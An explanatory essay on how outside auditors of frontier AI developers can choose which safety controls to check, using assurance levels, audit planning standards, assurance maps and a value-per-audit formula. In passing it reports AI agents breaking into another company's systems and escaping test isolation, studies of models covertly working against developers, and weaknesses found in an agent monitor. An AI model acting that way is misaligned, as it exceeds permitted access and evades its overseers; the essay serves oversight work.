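# Choosing which safety controls of AI systems outside auditors should check

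## What outside auditors of AI check, and why they must choose

In an outside audit of artificial intelligence (AI), an independent third party checks an AI developer's systems and practices, using information the public cannot see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and concluded that there were a growing number of narrower assessments but no full audits of the most capable AI systems. Demand for audits rose sharply in 2026, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems, and after six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The number of people able to carry out audits has not kept up with demand.

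### One filter and the terms that describe it

Suppose a company offers a chatbot that can answer advanced microbiology questions. To keep it from helping anyone build a biological weapon, the company installs a second, smaller model as a filter. It scans each request and draft answer and blocks the dangerous ones. The filter is a control, meaning a technical or organisational safeguard for preventing, detecting or limiting harm. A rule that two managers must sign off before anyone loosens the filter is also a control.

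A key control is one whose failure would leave a serious risk uncovered because no other control would catch it in time. A broken filter does limited damage if the model itself reliably refuses such requests. But the filter is a key control if a patient user can persuade the model to answer and staff look at suspicious conversations only a week later, because the user would have the recipe before anyone noticed.

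An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. One evaluation might measure whether the model, with the filter off, can guide a novice through growing a pathogen; another might count how often experts get past the filter in a week of trying. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such tests as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. An audit is broader. Brundage and colleagues define it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Someone auditing the filter would run tests, but also read the log of changes to it, interview the engineers and compare the company's written policy with what the staff do. Evaluations and audits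 produce assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a control exists and works.

A control can fail in its design or in its operation. Design effectiveness is whether the control would work if staff applied it as described. A filter that judges one conversation at a time has a design weakness, because a user can spread a dangerous request over several harmless-looking chats. Operating effectiveness is whether staff apply the control and it works in practice. A well-designed filter fails in operation if an engineer has loosened its threshold to reduce false alarms, or if one large customer's version of the chatbot runs without it. Brundage and colleagues list changes of this kind (a different classifier, a looser threshold, new routing for some users or at some times of day) and point out that each can alter the potential for misuse while the underlying model stays the same.

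Inherent risk is the risk without any controls, meaning what the model could do for an attacker if no filter stopped it. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls in place. To put an upper bound on the risk, auditors need to test versions of a system without its guardrails, and Brundage and colleagues ask developers to provide these versions.

A developer's statement that residual risk is low already assumes that the filter works. An auditor who used that statement to pick targets would skip the filter and leave untested the assumption that most needs testing. Starting from inherent risk (the risk before any controls are applied) avoids this and also brings in controls that look unrelated. A thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without the filter, so the security around the weights also reduces the same biological risk.

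### Who checks a developer

The engineers who run the filter check it first. They see its alerts every day and know its weak spots better than any outsider will. A company can have them record what they know in a control self-assessment, a structured check of controls by the people who run them. But these engineers also have a release date to meet. Internal risk and audit teams are more independent because they do not run the filter, but they work for the same executives. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow a review or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead.

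Outside auditors partly escape that pressure, but until recently few had much access. In the December 2025 survey, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They concentrated on what models can do and tend to do, and comparatively few looked at safeguards, platform-level controls or a company's safety culture.

Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. They may be especially well placed to check the filter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers third-party assessment especially helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or expertise. But governments struggle to hire and keep many people with such expertise, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors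 under public oversight, roughly as in financial auditing.

These layers may still leave gaps. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do unaided, will assess alignment (whether a model pursues what its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. All four jobs concern misbehaviour by the models themselves. That priority is defensible after the summer's incidents, but none of the four jobs, as described, would show whether a filter against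 biological-weapons help works in a public product. Perhaps a government institute or an internal team already checks this, but someone has to find out before deciding where the next auditor should go.

### Four levels of assurance

How deeply to audit is a separate decision from which controls to cover. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by how far its conclusions depend on trusting what the company says. The costs and readiness dates below are their estimates from January 2026.

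| Level | Length and access | What it can still miss | Rough cost | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; test access to one system, some internal documents, key interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Yes, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to key systems, sample logs, decision records, staff across several functions | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
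| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware verification, unannounced inspections | Entirely new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

For the filter, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 auditor can switch the filter on and off and measure the difference, which provides considerable evidence about its design and the inherent risk behind it, but largely accepts the company's account of its own practice. Starting at AAL-2, auditors also verify that the systems they examined are the ones the company has deployed, and look for gaps between policy and practice. Good evidence on operating effectiveness therefore requires at least an AAL-2 audit, at roughly two to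 three times the price of AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI (general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the time of writing, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

The paper describes its dollar figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty, and they are best read as orders of magnitude. Several of its 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know what outside auditing involves but also have a stake in seeing more of it.

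### How scarce auditors are

Engagements from later in 2026 allow a rough check in working days instead of dollars. In October METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, but they spent about 30 working days on essentially one control. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI, which puts six people inside the company for four months, or around 500 working days. At 30 days per control, that team could test about seventeen controls if it did nothing else. This estimate is crude, because a sign-off rule takes less time to check than a monitoring system. Still, a company that trains, stores, deploys and monitors many versions of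 many models will have far more than seventeen controls.

Hiring more auditors is the obvious remedy, but it is slow. The Frontier Model Forum says that few third-party organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, with no agreement on who should pay them. METR, one of the best known, has a staff of 30, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. In the autumn of 2026 METR published reviews of two sections of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as well as the monitoring test at OpenAI, and it took on embedded work at both companies. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to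 hire enough researchers despite having raised funds. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, so six large companies may be drawing on the same small pool at once.

Even the auditors already at work have little time. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Evaluators often share a single connection with a usage cap, which rules out large tests. The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* allowed one month to assess four companies. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's July incident had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't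 look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers. Automation may eventually make audits cheaper, but on that evidence it does not yet make up for the shortage of auditors.

Limited access also restricts what auditors can check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the November programme much more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site,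 confined to one family of internal tests. Publication is limited too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which Apollo Research may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Under the same terms, OpenAI also cannot request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers what it could not examine. These concessions are real, but the developer still has a large say in which controls an outsider gets to see.

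Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks access is the root of the problem. He told Axios that companies let evaluators in voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on their good side, and he sees short testing windows and limited connections as consequences. If he is right, a legal right of access would relieve much of the shortage, but not all of it, because wider access gives auditors more to check without giving them more time. Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests this problem. It gives a six-person team the employee-level access that critics say is missing at OpenAI. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people with an employee's access also face an employee's volume of documents, and would spend most of their capacity just keeping up. Krell's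 firm works in AI security and he was reacting to an announcement, not reporting on the team's work, but the arithmetic above supports the same conclusion.

Auditors who don't decide deliberately what to check will still end up checking some controls and not others. Brundage and colleagues warn that it is easy, often without meaning to, to audit whatever is easiest to examine at the expense of what matters most to the risk. A flagship chatbot with tidy documentation is much easier to examine than an internal research model with broad permissions and no public users. Findings can also go out of date quickly. If someone changes the filter's threshold, a conclusion about the filter can mislead within days or weeks. An auditor with 500 working days at one developer therefore has to make three decisions together: which controls to check, how deeply to check each one, and when to check again.

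## An audit plan for an AI developer, worked through

Internal auditors at banks, listed companies and public agencies have long had more controls than they have time to check. They work inside an organisation but report to its board, not to the managers whose work they examine. Their global association, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), publishes standards for choosing what to audit. Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argued that AI companies should set up such teams and noted that none seemed to have one, but it did not specify what a team would do day to day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) addressed that question. Its appendix applies the IIA's planning method to AI with illustrative examples, and most of it is equally useful to outside auditors.

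Auditors using this method spend their time where the risk is greatest, instead of auditing each department in turn. The method has five stages: learn how the organisation works, rank its risks, list everything an auditor could examine, choose what to audit from the list, and carry out the audits.

### From a risk to a list of controls

In the first stage, auditors read the developer's strategy, board papers, regulatory filings and published safety framework (the document in which it commits to safeguards as its models grow more capable). In the second, they review incident records, near misses and test results, and write a risk register, which lists and scores what could go wrong. In the sample register from Gomez and colleagues, three risks have the top score of 15: a catastrophic cyberattack by outsiders using the model, theft of the model's weights by a state, and help with chemical,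 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A capability test that overlooks a dangerous ability scores 10, and misuse of an unreleased model inside the company scores 8. Three of the five entries, including the one on weapons, have no date of last assessment, and in a real register an auditor should treat undated scores as guesses.

The third stage produces the audit universe, the full list of auditable units. Gomez and colleagues build it by tracing how a harm would happen. For the cyberattack, they map the pathways by which a malicious user could use the model's abilities to cause damage, break one pathway into steps, and look for the controls that should stop the attacker along the way. Each control is a candidate for audit.

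| Auditable unit | Level | What an audit should establish |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Model | The tests reveal cyber-offensive abilities before release |
| Safety classifier | Model | It reliably blocks harmful output even when users try to get round it |
| Monitoring after release | System | It detects misuse in the live product |
| Incident response | System | Staff can contain and repair confirmed misuse |
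| Release decision | Governance | Decision-makers give cyber risks proper weight |

Working backwards from the harm helps an auditor identify controls that a test of the model would not cover, such as the response team. It also shows which controls serve several purposes. The response team would have to act if someone stole the model's weights, so an auditor who counts only its role in stopping cyber misuse will undervalue it.

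### From the list to auditor-days

In the fourth stage, the head of internal audit proposes a plan and the board approves it. The sample plan includes three of the five units: 100 auditor-days on the capability evaluation in the first quarter, 100 on the classifier in the second, and 80 on incident response in the third. The capability evaluation comes first because its residual risk is the highest and still rising, and other assurance relies on it. Incident response is included because its residual risk is high and nobody has tested it.

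That makes 280 days for three controls against one risk. At this rate, Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI would cover about five controls, rather than the seventeen suggested by METR's monitoring test. Gomez and colleagues offer their day counts as illustrations and give no evidence for them. But it is plausible that their audits would take this much longer per control than METR's test, because besides attacking a system, the auditors read its procedures, incident records and production data, and interview the people who run it.

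The sample plan leaves out monitoring and the release decision. Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), auditors may omit a high-risk area but must tell the board why. They should also reserve a percentage of their hours for unexpected work and list the audits they would do next if they had more resources. These rules are in Standard 9.4, although Gomez and colleagues cite 9.1. An outside auditor could publish the same kind of list so that readers could see what had not been checked.

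Revising the plan takes little work compared with carrying it out. The IIA requires a fresh risk assessment at least once a year and says fast-changing organisations may need to update the plan as often as every month. Gomez and colleagues consider an annual plan with regular updates, for example every quarter, the minimum for an AI developer, since an update mostly takes the time of one executive.

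In the fifth stage, auditors test whether each control is well designed and works in practice, report to management and the board, and follow up on repairs. The sample finding is about incident response. The company's logs keep too little of the conversations around an incident, and a standard retention rule deleted key data before investigators reached it. Testing the model could not have revealed that the retention rule was weakening this safety control. The auditors recommend keeping the records of flagged sessions longer, perhaps for 90 days, and name an owner and a deadline in their report.

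The three levels in the earlier table differ in what they cost and in how long their findings last:

| Level of audit | Cost | How fast findings go stale | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | High | Fast | Whether the weights are safe from theft |
| System | Medium | At a moderate rate | How often attacks on the model succeed |
| Governance | Low | Slowly | Whether the technical safeguards work |

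Model-level audits need scarce specialists, and attackers keep finding new ways past a model's safeguards, so auditors must repeat the tests often. System-level audits can borrow methods and staff from ordinary IT auditing, and logging or access controls change more slowly than models do. Governance-level audits mainly involve interviews and document reviews, and lines of authority seldom change. These ratings are judgements, and the one for governance may be too generous. Gomez and colleagues note that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and that such growth creates new teams that may depart from established processes.

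Governance audits are cheap and durable, which will appeal to an auditor with few days, but a company can have good governance on paper and still fail technically. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017. Gomez and colleagues think audits that combine all three levels give the most lasting assurance but have the highest total cost. A cheaper version would follow a single decision down through the levels. The auditor would read the record of one release, find the classifier the decision relied on, and test whether that classifier is running in the product.

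### Planning from outside

Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. But internal auditors have a standing mandate from the board and, in principle, access to everything. Outside auditors have neither, which affects every stage of the plan.

The first change is to how an outside auditor ranks risks. Gomez and colleagues would concentrate audits where residual risk is highest. An internal team that has tested the controls for years can estimate residual risk from its own results, but a newcomer has only the developer's estimate. Under the IIA standards, even internal auditors should rely on management's information about risks only after concluding that its risk management is effective. An outsider should therefore start from inherent risk and treat a control as reducing it only when there is evidence that it does.

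Outsiders also find it harder to know whether the audit universe is complete. Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, or recording what the company uses its computing power for, which could reveal a training run or internal model that nobody had mentioned. This is technically difficult, and at the lower assurance levels auditors will mostly have to rely on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to change the scope as they learn more, because a narrow scope can let a company meet its commitments in form but not in substance.

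The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on the information the developer shares. An auditor can learn only what the company intends from policies and organisation charts, but can judge a control's design from procedures and system documentation. To judge whether a control works in practice, the auditor needs interviews and incident records and, for technical controls, logs and test results. The technical material is the most dangerous to leak, so Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors view it in monitored, time-limited sessions in secure rooms without a network connection. If that is impossible, they want auditors to claim only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

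Finally, a finding prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and outside auditors may have left by the time repairs are due, while internal auditors are still there. The contract should therefore provide for a return visit, or an internal audit team can track the repairs and the outsider can later check a sample of them. Gomez and colleagues favour a similar arrangement, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. Such a partnership gives the company better audits, but an outsider who publishes a conclusion in their own name still has to verify what the internal team supplies.

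### Mapping what others already check

Before choosing what to audit, auditors need to know what others already check. The IIA recommends an assurance map, a table that lists an organisation's risks, shows who checks each one, inside or outside the organisation, and rates how much assurance each risk receives. The IIA's current guidance is *Coordination and Reliance* (2025), which replaced a 2018 guide to making these maps. Each organisation has to adapt the risks, assurance providers and ratings in the accompanying template.

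For an AI developer, a map with one row for each key control is more useful, because a broad heading such as "cyber misuse" can look well covered even when nobody has checked one of the controls under it. The map below is invented. Its last column gives the estimated chance that existing checks would catch a defect in the control. "Isolation" means the barriers that keep a model under test away from the internet and other people's systems.

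| Key control | Who checks it now | How well and how recently | Chance of catching a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | Internal red team (staff who attack the system to find weaknesses); a government institute | Realistic attacks, last month | 0.80 |
| Weight security | A commercial security certifier | General IT controls, ten months ago | 0.50 |
| Capability evaluation | An outside evaluator | Repeated a sample of tests on the previous model | 0.60 |
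| Isolation of test environments | The engineers who built it | Self-assessment only | 0.10 |
| Release decision | Internal risk team | Read the minutes a year ago | 0.20 |

*Five steps to create an assurance map*, from the Chartered IIA, the British professional body, recommends using the results of a control self-assessment as a source for a first map. Those results are a quick way to learn who does what, but they aren't enough to complete the last column, because engineers who missed a flaw when they built the barriers may well miss it again when they fill in the self-assessment.

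The IIA's rules on reliance help with those estimates. Before relying on someone else's work, an auditor should examine the provider's conflicts of interest, reporting lines, qualifications and methods, and whether the evidence supports the findings. The auditor must record the reasons for relying on the work and remains responsible for the conclusion. If the work is inadequate, the auditor can retest it or start over. Auditors should also reconsider their reliance periodically, because a check that was good last year may have lapsed.

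The security certificate in the second row may come from a competent, independent certifier who examined office networks but not the machines that hold the weights. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see the results of separate security assessments. The lead auditor can then make sure there is no gap between ordinary security risks, such as theft of intellectual property, and AI-specific ones, such as tampering with a model's training data.

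If a check looks sound, IIA-Australia's *Coordination and Reliance* suggests confirming that it works instead of auditing the underlying activity again. For the classifiers, an auditor could read a sample of the red team's records and repeat a few of its attacks, which might take days instead of weeks.

Managers may not welcome the result. The Chartered IIA warns that pointing out gaps can provoke negative reactions, because it leads to talk of costs, changed roles and outsourcing. It argues that auditors must point them out anyway, because the organisation then discusses which risks it can tolerate and where it needs assurance. AI developers have a better reason for caution, because a list of unchecked controls would also help an attacker. The auditor may have to give the full map to the board and publish only a summary.

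### A rule for choosing

The IIA tells auditors to consider the size of each risk, how well the controls work, what others cover, the time an audit would take and the good it would do. It gives no formula for combining these considerations. A simple one is:

**value of an audit = L × p × (1 − a) × d**

L is the loss if the control fails, on any consistent scale. p is the chance that the control is defective, a is the chance that other checks catch the defect (the last column of the map), and d is the chance that the audit catches the defect and someone fixes it. An audit prevents a loss only if the control is defective, other checks would have missed the defect, and the audit leads to a repair. The expected loss that the audit avoids is therefore p(1 − a)dL.

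In the formula, other controls affect L and other checks affect a. If staff would shut down a misused account within an hour, a failed classifier does less damage, so L is lower. If a red team tests the classifier every month, someone is more likely to notice a defect without the auditor's help, so a is higher.

Suppose an auditor has 100 days and must choose among the five controls in the map. The other estimates are invented too.

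| Control | L | p | a | d | Days | L × p | Value | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | 100 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 40 | 30 | 3.60 | 0.090 |
| Weight security | 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 5.00 | 0.100 |
| Capability evaluation | 90 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 45 | 18 | 4.32 | 0.096 |
| Isolation of test environments | 60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 20 | 15 | 9.45 | 0.473 |
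| Release decision | 80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 15 | 8 | 3.20 | 0.213 |

A conventional risk register multiplies impact by likelihood, which here means L × p. An auditor who ranked the controls that way would choose the classifiers and weight security. These take 90 days, which leaves too little time for any other control, and the plan is worth 3.60 + 5.00 = 8.60. Under the full formula, the best combination that fits into 100 days is isolation, the release decision and weight security. It is worth 9.45 + 3.20 + 5.00 = 17.65, about twice as much, and takes only 85 days. Most of the gain comes from isolation, which ranks fourth by L × p but which only its builders have checked.

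Now suppose a government institute has just tested the isolation thoroughly, so that a rises from 0.10 to 0.90. The value of auditing it falls from 9.45 to 1.05, and the best plan is now to audit the classifiers, the capability evaluation and the release decision, which is worth 11.12 and takes exactly 100 days. Weight security drops out of the plan, although nothing about it has changed, because auditing it takes 50 days and now leaves too little time for other worthwhile audits.

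Ranking audits by value per day, a common shortcut, would miss this plan. The auditor would choose the release decision first and weight security second, and only isolation would then fit into the 35 days left, for a total of 9.25. The shortcut fails because half an audit is usually worth much less than half the value of a full one, so the auditor has to compare whole combinations. Five controls give only 32 combinations, which a spreadsheet can check quickly. For longer lists, standard software can solve the same problem, known as the knapsack problem.

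The first plan left 15 days unused. The auditor could hold them as the reserve that the IIA recommends, but might do better to use them to check the map. The plan omits the classifiers only because of the map's estimate that existing checks catch 80% of their defects. If the true figure were below about 72%, auditing the classifiers would be worth more than auditing weight security and should replace it. A few days spent reviewing the red team's records might show whether the estimate is right before the auditor commits 50 days to weight security.

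The formula has no separate term for how quickly a finding becomes outdated. The easiest way to account for this is to include in L only the losses that could occur while the finding remains valid. A classifier audit that is out of date after three months would then score lower relative to a governance audit that stays valid for a year.

### Guesses, shared failures and misleading findings

All the inputs are guesses. Nobody has reliable failure rates for the isolation of AI test environments, and the product of four guesses looks more exact than it is. AI auditors also lack the long record of results that inspectors of schools or hospitals can test their scores against. Anyone inventing an example after the July 2026 incident at OpenAI knows that agents can escape from a test, and this hindsight may lead them to score isolation higher than an auditor would have that spring.

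But the auditor can work out how wrong a guess would have to be to change the plan. In the original example, isolation belongs in the best combination unless its L, p or d is less than about a third of the estimate, or other checks catch more than about 72% of its defects, so that choice is fairly safe. The choice of weight security is more sensitive to error, because the capability evaluation would replace it if existing checks caught 57% of weight-security defects instead of 50%. But a mistake here would matter little, since the two plans differ by only 0.68 out of 17.65. Auditors can work on the estimates that would change the total a lot instead of refining ones like this.

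An auditor who distrusted everyone else's checks might set every a to zero, but that is also an estimate, and probably a bad one. In the example, the auditor would then check the classifiers, the capability evaluation and the release decision. If the map is right, that plan is worth 11.12 instead of 17.65, because it spends 85 of the 100 days on the two controls that others check best.

The estimate d is the most open to abuse. If a developer withholds logs, an audit of the control is less likely to find anything, so d falls and the control ranks lower. A developer could therefore keep auditors away from a weak control by making it hard to examine. Brundage and colleagues propose a remedy from financial auditing, which is that the auditor should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. In the formula, that means raising p when the refusal lowers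 d. If the audit still cannot go ahead, the report should say that the company refused access.

A second objection is that controls fail together. Suppose the classifier and the red team both learned from the same collection of known attacks. A new style of attack would then get past the classifier and never appear in the red team's tests. If existing checks missed, for this reason, half the defects they are assumed to catch in the map, *a* would fall from 0.80 to 0.40. The value of auditing the classifiers would triple to 10.80, the highest in the table, and they would replace weight security in the best plan. The values of separate audits also can't simply be added, because where either of two controls would stop the same harm, repairing one makes the other less important.

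To handle both problems, the auditor should score some controls as a group. The auditor is already comparing combinations, and can estimate a combination's value as a whole where its members share a purpose or a weakness. Anything that several controls depend on should have its own line in the audit universe. For instance, monitoring and incident response both need good logs, so a faulty retention rule like the one in the sample finding could weaken both. The L for the logs should include the losses from every control that relies on them. This takes more judgement than filling in five separate rows, and auditors will still miss some connections.

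The hardest objection to answer, from Brundage and colleagues, is that an audit can be right about the part it examined and still mislead people about the company. They call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it arises, apart from changes to a system after the audit.

One problem is portfolio blindness. A developer runs many systems, including internal research models, previews for business partners, versions adapted for single customers, and copies of a model in a customer's own data centre. An auditor may correctly find that the flagship chatbot is well controlled but miss that one of the other systems is much riskier.

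Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe product. A model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still do harm when agent software lets it use a series of tools over a long task. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying abilities can keep the overall risk low. Auditors therefore can't establish whether the product is safe by testing the model and the software separately.

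The last is a mismatch between security boundaries. A company may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but leave its training systems or stored weights relatively exposed. An audit of the public service alone would then underestimate the risk of theft. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

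The formula ranks only what is on the list, so the auditor has to deal with these errors when drawing up the audit universe. "Misuse classifiers" should become several entries, one for each product or customer version that might run with different settings. Some entries should cover combinations, such as an attempt to carry out a complete attack using the whole product with its tools switched on. For each valuable asset, the auditor should find the weakest route to it and score that route, even if the company guards the most obvious one well. The auditor should also spend some of the reserve days looking for systems missing from the list.

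Checking more controls takes more days, and 100 days is not enough to audit a whole company. Brundage and colleagues think company-wide auditing is the best basis for confident conclusions, but they accept that it is hard to achieve. Until this is feasible, they want published findings to state the assumptions under which the audited parts represent the whole company. After the 85-day plan in the example, the auditor could report on isolation, the release decision and weight security, but only for the systems and versions examined. The auditor could not call the developer's safeguards adequate overall, and should name the classifiers and the capability evaluation in the report as controls for which it relied on other people's checks.

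## US company accounts: testing fewer controls after Sarbanes-Oxley

Auditors of US companies have tried testing almost every control, which is the main alternative to choosing among them. After major accounting failures at Enron, WorldCom and other companies from 2001 on, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 of the act covers a company's internal controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that nobody may both order goods and approve the payment. Managers must assess these controls every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must check them too. The act also created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises.

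In 2004 the PCAOB issued Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS 2), which set very prescriptive rules for these audits. Companies and auditors both complained that AS 2 led to testing too many insignificant controls, according to the article *Jury Is Out on Impact of AS5* (2007). Companies feared leaving out a small control that the auditor would later consider important. The work was expensive. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, cites a study of companies whose controls first became subject to an auditor's check between 2004 and 2007. Their audit fees rose by more than 50% in that first year, compared with about 8% at companies already subject to the check.

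In 2007 the PCAOB replaced AS 2 with Auditing Standard No. 5 (AS 5, now numbered AS 2201) to remove procedures that an effective audit did not need. Under AS 5, auditors start from the accounts and test only the controls needed to prevent or catch a serious error in them.

### From the accounts down to the controls

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), an auditor has to find out whether a company has a material weakness. This is a deficiency in its controls, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company won't prevent or catch a material error in its accounts in time. An error is material if it is big or important enough to influence a reasonable investor. Auditors usually set a monetary threshold for this before they start, often 5% of pre-tax profit. One material weakness is enough for an unfavourable opinion, but auditors don't have to search for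 less severe deficiencies.

An invented chain of furniture shops has a pre-tax profit of $100 million, so an error of $5 million would be material. The auditor starts by asking which accounts could contain an error that big, alone or combined with other errors. Sales and stock could, unlike petty cash. The PCAOB wants auditors to decide this on inherent risk, and an outside AI auditor should start there too. For each remaining account, the auditor identifies the claims managers implicitly make by publishing the figure, for instance that the sales happened and belong to this year.

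Next, the auditor looks for the points where an error could enter the accounts. The best way is often a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from beginning to end, using the same documents and software as the staff and questioning them about their work. At the furniture chain, the auditor might follow the sale of a sofa from the order to the annual accounts and find that a shop manager chasing a bonus could record a sale in December for a sofa that the customer receives in January. If enough shops did this, the year's figures could be wrong by more than $5 million.

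The auditor considers controls that operate across the whole company before those in the shops. Some, such as the board's oversight of financial reporting, have a broad influence but would not catch a particular error. Others monitor lower-level controls, which the auditor can test less if the monitoring works well. A few are precise enough to catch a material error by themselves, so the auditor need not test other controls for the risk of that error.

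Suppose the chain's finance director compares December sales with delivery records and investigates any difference above $1 million. That would catch a $5 million error, so the auditor can test the comparison without testing controls at the shops. If the director investigated only differences above $20 million, the auditor would have to test a lower-level control, perhaps the software that blocks an invoice until the driver confirms delivery.

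The chain may also have clerks who check a sample of invoices by hand. If the software deals with the risk well enough, the auditor can skip testing the clerks' checks, because the PCAOB does not require tests of redundant controls unless redundancy is one of the company's aims. The auditor still has to cover the risk, because the standard requires evidence about the controls over every relevant claim in every significant account. Financial auditors therefore save most of their effort by testing fewer controls for each serious risk, whereas the AI auditor with 100 days had to leave whole risks to other people's checks.

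How much evidence an auditor needs about a chosen control depends on how likely the control is to fail and whether a failure would amount to a material weakness. The auditor should gather more evidence if the control involves difficult judgements, has new people running it or protects an account with a history of errors. Asking staff whether the control works is never enough. Watching them use it provides stronger evidence, inspecting the records is better still, and performing the control again is usually best. For an AI filter, that would mean sending it dangerous requests.

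The PCAOB also forbids auditors who find no errors in the accounts to infer from this that a control works. An AI developer's clean incident record deserves the same caution, since perhaps nobody has yet tried hard to get past the filter.

### How much checking is enough

Besides testing controls, financial auditors check the figures themselves, for instance by comparing invoices with delivery notes. A standard textbook formula, the audit risk model, helps them decide how much of this to do:

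**audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

Audit risk is the chance that the accounts contain a material error and the auditor approves them. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's checks also miss it. Auditors can't change a company's inherent risk or control risk, so they choose an acceptable audit risk and work out how low detection risk has to be.

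Suppose the furniture chain's auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and puts the inherent risk of misdated December sales at 80%. Tests suggest that the controls would miss such an error 25% of the time. Detection risk can then be as high as 0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.25) = 0.25. If the tests instead show that the controls don't work at all, control risk is 100%, and detection risk must fall to 0.05 ÷ 0.80 = 0.0625. Suppose also that a material error means at least 5% of December invoices have the wrong date. The chance that n randomly chosen invoices are all correct is then at most 0.95ⁿ. To keep that chance within the allowed detection risk, the auditor needs 28 invoices if the controls work as expected and 55 if they don't work at all.

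When a control fails, an auditor of company accounts can make up for it with little extra work by checking 27 more invoices. AI auditors often have no such fallback. If a developer's defences against theft of its weights turn out to be weak, the auditor can't make up for it by sampling a few more records, and a thief may have left no trace. AI audits therefore depend more on testing the controls themselves.

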